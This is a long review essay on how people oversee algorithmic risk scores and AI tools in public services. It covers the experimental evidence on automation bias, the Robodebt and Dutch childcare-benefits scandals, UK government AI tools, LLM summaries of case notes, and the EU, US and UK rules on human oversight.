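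In a 2021 experiment reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen separated people's estimates of risk from the weight they gave risk when making decisions. Suppose two people both think that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. One releases him because he would lose his job if jailed. The other jails him because seeing a risk score has led her to give risk more weight, even though it hasn't changed her estimate.

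The experiment's 2,140 participants had no professional experience making such decisions. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate. In the bail task, scores also made participants respond more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government loans for home improvements, scores made participants more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

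This supports the argument for judging tools by decisions and outcomes, since the scores would have passed a test of forecasting alone. But the participants had no case file, no colleagues and no defendant in front of them. Kawakami and colleagues add that such experiments often give the algorithm all the relevant information that the person has. This removes an advantage people can have in practice, such as what a call screener has just learned from a child's teacher.

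### When people with AI do better than either alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That comparison is a strict test. If a caseworker is right 70% of the time, a tool 80% and the two together 75%, the pair fails because it is less accurate than the tool alone, even though the tool helped the caseworker. In the meta-analysis, people with AI did better on average than people without it, and an agency that must leave the decision to a person can reasonably care more about that result.

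Combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between options, and showed more promise when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing. When people were better than the AI at a task, working together tended to improve results further, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing wrong advice. Courts and child-protection agencies mostly choose between options, so the average result gives them reason for caution, though few of the experiments resembled their work.

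The meta-analysis covers studies published up to mid-2023, before today's language models. In their newer review, Wang and Baiocchi did not examine whether people working with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone.

Language models could address one of the call screeners' complaints, because they can read a new allegation instead of reducing it to a category. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reading at a large Canadian child-welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used Llama 3.1, which the agency could run without sending confidential records elsewhere, to find case notes about a family's progress toward agreed goals. The model could flag progress, but it missed developments that took social-work training to recognize, which are the ones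 workers would most want help finding. Much stronger models now exist and may catch these developments.

Moon and colleagues did not test whether workers made better decisions with the model. The Kenyan trials of AI Consult provide better evidence on how workers respond to a language model. Clinicians in those trials often followed good advice only partly.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Changing the score that college admissions officers saw made little difference to their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The experiment used two models built with the same method but different years of data, because deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unfair. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73%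 of applicants different scores on a 1-to-10 scale. Officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

When the two models gave an applicant different scores, the scores were about two points apart on average. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently have larger effects.

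Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary choice of model had little influence on admissions. This is right in percentage points, but so few applicants were admitted that an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the experiment cannot rule out an increase of that size.

Every application came with a score, so the experiment also cannot show whether having scores affected admissions. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but ignored small differences between them. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation. A court that attaches a recommendation to each score might get a different result.

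### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated tool even when the available information shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with about 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Experience therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

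Evidence from public services is more mixed. Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, which suggests they did not have a strong automation bias. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. The less-experienced workers could have been deferring to the scores, but senior workers were also much more likely to investigate at any given score, so they may have had a different standard for when to investigate. As senior workers leave, the office will have fewer people who learned to judge a report without a score.

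Workers who follow a score to avoid trouble with management do not have automation bias. They may know the score is wrong, so training them to spot errors would not help unless the agency also stopped discouraging overrides.

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes about a group, and rejecting it otherwise. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments that tested for selective adherence and automation bias. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

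The pattern did not appear in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the result may not hold when there has been no recent scandal.

The racial pattern in Kentucky judges' overrides is evidence of selective adherence in real decisions. In the Douglas County transcripts, teams accepted scores that matched their own views and looked for faults in those that did not, a form of selective adherence that need not involve stereotypes.

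### Changing when and how people see advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice: having them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 online participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the advice immediately with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most.

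Douglas and Allegheny counties both had workers make an initial judgment before opening the score. Neither compared this with showing the score first, so there is no estimate of its effect in a real service. The Douglas transcripts suggest a drawback: a team may defend a decision it has already reached.

Deferring to a tool less often improves decisions only if the caseworker is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 families, and the tool is right about 60 of them. A caseworker who defers to the tool in a random half of the cases will be right about 50 families, while one who decides first and defers in only ten random cases will be right about 42. If the tool is right about only 40 families, the first caseworker will still be right about 50, but the second will be right about 58.

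In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Gali Noti and Yiling Chen built a system that gave advice only when it was likely to improve the person's decision. Online participants did better with this system than with one that gave advice in every case. AI Consult applies a related principle in clinics, interrupting clinicians only when it detects a serious problem. The Kenyan trials compared AI Consult with no tool, so they did not test whether this works better than interrupting every visit.

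In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) showed online participants how confident a model was in each prediction. This helped participants trust the model more when its predictions were more reliable, but did not by itself improve their decisions. A warning that the model is unsure can improve a decision only if the person has information the model lacks.

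Wisconsin's dropout system gave a margin of error for its scores, and the Swiss job-center tool marked options as tied when it could not rank them. Neither service tested whether that information helped. The admissions experiment did not test it either, because officers saw only one score and did not learn that another model disagreed.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, compares groups with individuals in an online task about reoffending. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Child-protection teams in Douglas County relied on the score very little, so the finding may not apply to professionals who meet every week and know their cases.

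Larimer County's teams also made decisions as a group, and children there seem to have done better when the team had a score. But every case went to a team, with or without a score, so the trial cannot show whether group discussion helped.

The separate effects of these four remedies have therefore not been measured in these public services. A county that already holds team meetings could test the first at little cost by randomly choosing which teams see the score before their discussion and which see it afterward.

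## Official records and rules on tools that leave the decision to a person

Governments often answer worries about a risk score by promising that a person will make the final decision, but human involvement does not always prevent wrong decisions. The Netherlands had a scandal over wrongly reclaimed benefits even though it had kept officials in the checking process, as did Australia after taking them out.

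### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. It involved no forecasting. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money.

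Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission considered the removal of human checks a key reason for the harm. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. An official who did the same calculation by hand would therefore have produced the same unlawful debt.

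The Dutch tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to help choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials got no explanation of why an application had a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

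The model flagged some parents for investigation, and officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. Either way, a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay a full year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts all shared the blame, and the government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry assigned blame just as widely in 2024.

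In Australia, an official with time to ask for a payslip could have stopped many of the false debts. Dutch officials did review cases, but this did not protect the parents, because the officials were given no reasons that they could check and were enforcing a rule that treated a small gap in paperwork like fraud. These two cases are not a controlled comparison, so they can't show how much difference human review makes in general. But a more accurate model would not have fixed the Dutch system, because the action that followed a review was so harsh.

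### What British agencies now run

UK central government departments are expected to publish a record of each algorithm that affects the public, although no law requires it. These records, together with letters and answers to members of parliament (MPs), describe in unusual detail tools that leave the decision to a person.

| Tool | Decision it feeds into | Published effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
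| Fraud model for benefit advances | Whether to pay an advance | About 7,000 requests refused in three years |
| Model for choosing benefit claims to review (in testing) | Which claims staff check | Apparently none yet |
| Summaries of barring referrals | Whether a referral goes further | None |
| Summaries of asylum interviews | Whether to grant asylum | Apparently none |
| AI assistant for social workers in Swindon | What care an adult needs | None, only time saved |

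### A fraud model that staff cannot see

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants waiting for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. Since 2021 a model has flagged requests with a high risk of fraud, and an employee decides whether to pay.

Unlike most of the tools described so far, DWP's model does not show its score to the worker. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, employees receive a mixture of flagged requests and requests from a randomly chosen control group. DWP does not tell them the risk rating or that a model made the referral. This limits automation bias, because employees cannot defer to a score they do not see. The control group gives DWP a baseline for judging the model, and flagged requests turn out to be fraudulent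 about three times as often as requests in that group.

However, the savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's top civil servant, reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. DWP pays about 1.4 million advances a year. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. The department later sent MPs a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness, in July 2026.

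A more basic problem is that DWP counts a flag as correct if an employee refuses the advance. If employees wrongly refuse honest claimants whom the model flagged, the model looks more accurate. The department could check this by having a second employee thoroughly investigate a sample of refusals. Schofield also wrote that DWP has no formal program of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The control group might provide a rough estimate if it is large enough.

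The evidence on fairness is limited for similar reasons. The department could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions for it to study race, sex or disability. The model flagged claimants aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused a smaller share of the older group's flagged requests. This suggests the model flags too many older people.

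The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and employees refused the same share of flagged requests in both groups. DWP treats this as a warning sign because it expects employees to refuse a higher share of flagged requests in the group flagged more often. However, a model that flags people in proportion to fraud can produce the same pattern. For example, if 40 of every 1,000 requests in one group and 20 of every 1,000 in another are fraudulent, a model that flags 80 and 40 per 1,000, and is right half the time in both groups, would fail DWP's test. The figures for non-UK nationals therefore do not show that the model is unfair. They do not show that it is fair either, because they are based on employees' refusals.

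DWP plans to retrain the model. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has accepted that the department's safeguards against bias are effective, relying partly on the fairness assessment. Outsiders have less information. In the model's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld even the model's name, saying that details could help fraudsters. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields.

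### Choosing which claims to review

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a second model to help choose existing claims for checking. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that a minister had told MPs a month earlier that the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not involve suspicion of fraud. That distinction may not reassure claimants who have to produce months of bank statements.

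DWP already carries out these reviews without the model. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Schofield said that DWP expected to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on them. A useful test would therefore compare claims chosen by the model with claims chosen the existing way, and count underpayments that staff corrected as well as overpayments. It should also record how many people lost money during a review and were later found to be entitled to it. DWP has some experience with this kind of work. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, it has piloted and refined new ideas before expanding them, though not consistently.

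### Summaries that caseworkers read first

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff who may have caused harm. About 16 caseworkers make the first assessment of roughly 1,200 referrals a month. Under DBS guidance, they must decide at this stage whether a case falls within the service's legal powers, partly by looking for evidence that the person has done something relevant or poses a risk.

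DBS caseworkers now receive an AI summary when they first open an online referral. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes extensively from the tool's transparency record, which DBS published in October 2026. The tool picks out key information and cites the document behind each point. DBS tested it on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but has not published how accurate the summaries are.

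DBS identified a risk that caseworkers will rely too much on the summaries. Its remedies are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that caseworkers must still read the source material. Automated checks also test whether each statement in a summary follows from the evidence the tool retrieved. Illingworth points out that these checks cannot catch an omission. If the tool misses the only page that describes an assault, the summary can still contain only accurate sentences and working citations.

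Illingworth goes further and treats the summaries as a decision that nobody needs to read the files. That is unfair to DBS, which requires caseworkers to read them. DBS has enough cases to test whether caseworkers still read the files as carefully. It could withhold the summary from a random quarter of referrals, or about 300 a month, and compare how many go on to the next stage with and without one. A second caseworker could also read a sample of the rejected files without a summary, which would partly solve the selective-labels problem.

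Since April 2026, the Home Office has used a language model to summarize asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), the department checked 203 of these summaries and 45 (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure could be anything from a missing reference to a serious mistake about why someone fled.

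Applicants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, even though they are best placed to notice mistakes in it. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also faults the Home Office for not adequately assessing how its tools affect the quality of decisions.

### What language models can recover from case notes

Councils are adopting language models for social work mainly to save time. In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut the average time to write up an assessment of an adult's care needs from four hours to an hour and a half, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The conversation with the person also shortened from 90 minutes to 30.

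The department presents both as savings. But the conversation is how the social worker finds out what someone needs. It may have got shorter because the worker no longer had to stop and take notes, or because the worker asked less. The announcement has no figures on whether people were assessed as needing the same care as before. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI projects in general. Council staff at a Cambridge workshop found it easy to count the time a tool saved but hard to establish whether the service had improved.

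The Canadian child-welfare study by Moon and colleagues shows which parts of a case a model might miss. The agency writes each family a plan of activities, such as attending counseling. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to classify 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether each showed progress on a planned activity. One researcher labeled every note by hand for comparison.

| Length of case | Agreement with the human label | Irrelevant notes wrongly marked as progress |
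|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 80% | 27% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78% | 32% |
| 233 to 387 days | 73% | 47% |
| 388 days or more | 73% | 38% |

The model was therefore least reliable on the long cases, the ones that worried the agency. In these cases, new problems had often made the plan outdated. For example, a plan might call for a father to communicate better with his child, but then a court puts him under house arrest and he cannot visit. A tool that looks for progress on the old plan is then looking for the wrong thing, even if it reads the text accurately.

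Some of the other mistakes would probably disappear with a better model. Llama 3.1 did not link a hospital's initials and the words "Form 1" to mental-health care. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model could not identify which parent had done what.

A stronger model would not resolve cases where professionals disagree. For example, one plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on visits, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating, which was not part of the job. Managers might say the plan had made no progress, while a frontline worker might disagree. Moon and colleagues suggest using language models to find relevant notes and leaving such judgments to staff. This division of labor is sensible as long as staff have time to read more than the notes the model finds. Models also cannot recover information that caseworkers never recorded.

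### What the rules require of the human

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stop it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and helping judges apply the law. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these duties for such uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

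In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, train the people who operate it, and make sure someone can intervene. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must have a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind the state courts and county child-protection agencies that run most of the US tools described earlier. A November 2025 executive order encourages states to use predictive analytics and AI in foster care, for instance to match children with caregivers, but does not require states to show that children do better as a result.

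UK law focuses on decisions made without human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. People affected by a significant decision of this kind have a right to be told about it, contest it and have a person review it. DWP makes some decisions this way and tells claimants how to ask for a review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). Government guidance on social care published in November 2026 adds principles on accountability and professional oversight.

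All three sets of rules weaken as the tool's official role shrinks. The UK safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. The US memorandum covers a tool only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The EU exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. An agency could argue that a summary is only preparatory, but a caseworker who reads it first may never notice what it left out.

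### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green, whose experiments with risk scores appeared in the previous section, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the policies rely on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as judging an algorithm's accuracy and overriding it only when it is wrong. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes bad tools look safe, so agencies can adopt tools they should have rejected. Frontline workers then get blamed for errors they fail to catch.

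Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Allegheny County's call screeners and a small minority of bail judges seemed able to oversee a tool, though most of the judges did not. The evidence suggests that this ability depends on the job and on what information the worker has that the tool lacks. This weakens Green's first criticism as a general claim about people, but strengthens his case for testing each kind of oversight before relying on it.

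Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which is that catching errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person. A defendant may be entitled to argue with someone who can be persuaded, and the public may want someone to hold responsible. A judge could serve both purposes even if they were no better than chance at spotting a bad score. They agree with Green that many existing laws are badly designed, and want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do. Specifying this would have helped in the Dutch case, where a reviewer with no explanation and no discretion could neither correct mistakes nor give parents a real hearing.

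Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions can be designed to account for this. For example, overseers could serve limited terms and decide in groups. These ideas, borrowed from democratic government, are plausible but also need testing. In the experiment on reoffending described earlier, groups relied on an AI more than individuals did, even when it was wrong.

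Green's proposal, like the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues would place on developers, may also keep a worse system in use for longer, because an agency would have to justify a new tool but not its existing practice.

### Evidence of better outcomes before deployment

None of these rules requires an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that people using it make better decisions or get better results. The US memorandum comes closest, because an agency's testing has to reflect what it expects to happen in the real world and identify the expected benefits, but those benefits can be forecasts that nobody has checked. The EU requires developers to test accuracy and many public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights, but a tool could pass both without changing any decisions. Canada requires federal departments to publish information on how well their automated systems meet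 the aims of a program, but only after the systems are in operation.

A practical reason for the gap is that an agency cannot know how a tool affects its staff until some of them have used it, so a strict rule would ban the trial that could produce the evidence. Lawmakers could avoid this by approving tools in stages. An agency would first use the tool in a random share of cases for a fixed period, and could extend it to the rest only after publishing the results. DWP already sends its staff randomly chosen requests alongside the ones its model flags, which suggests a large benefits office can run this kind of comparison as part of its ordinary work.
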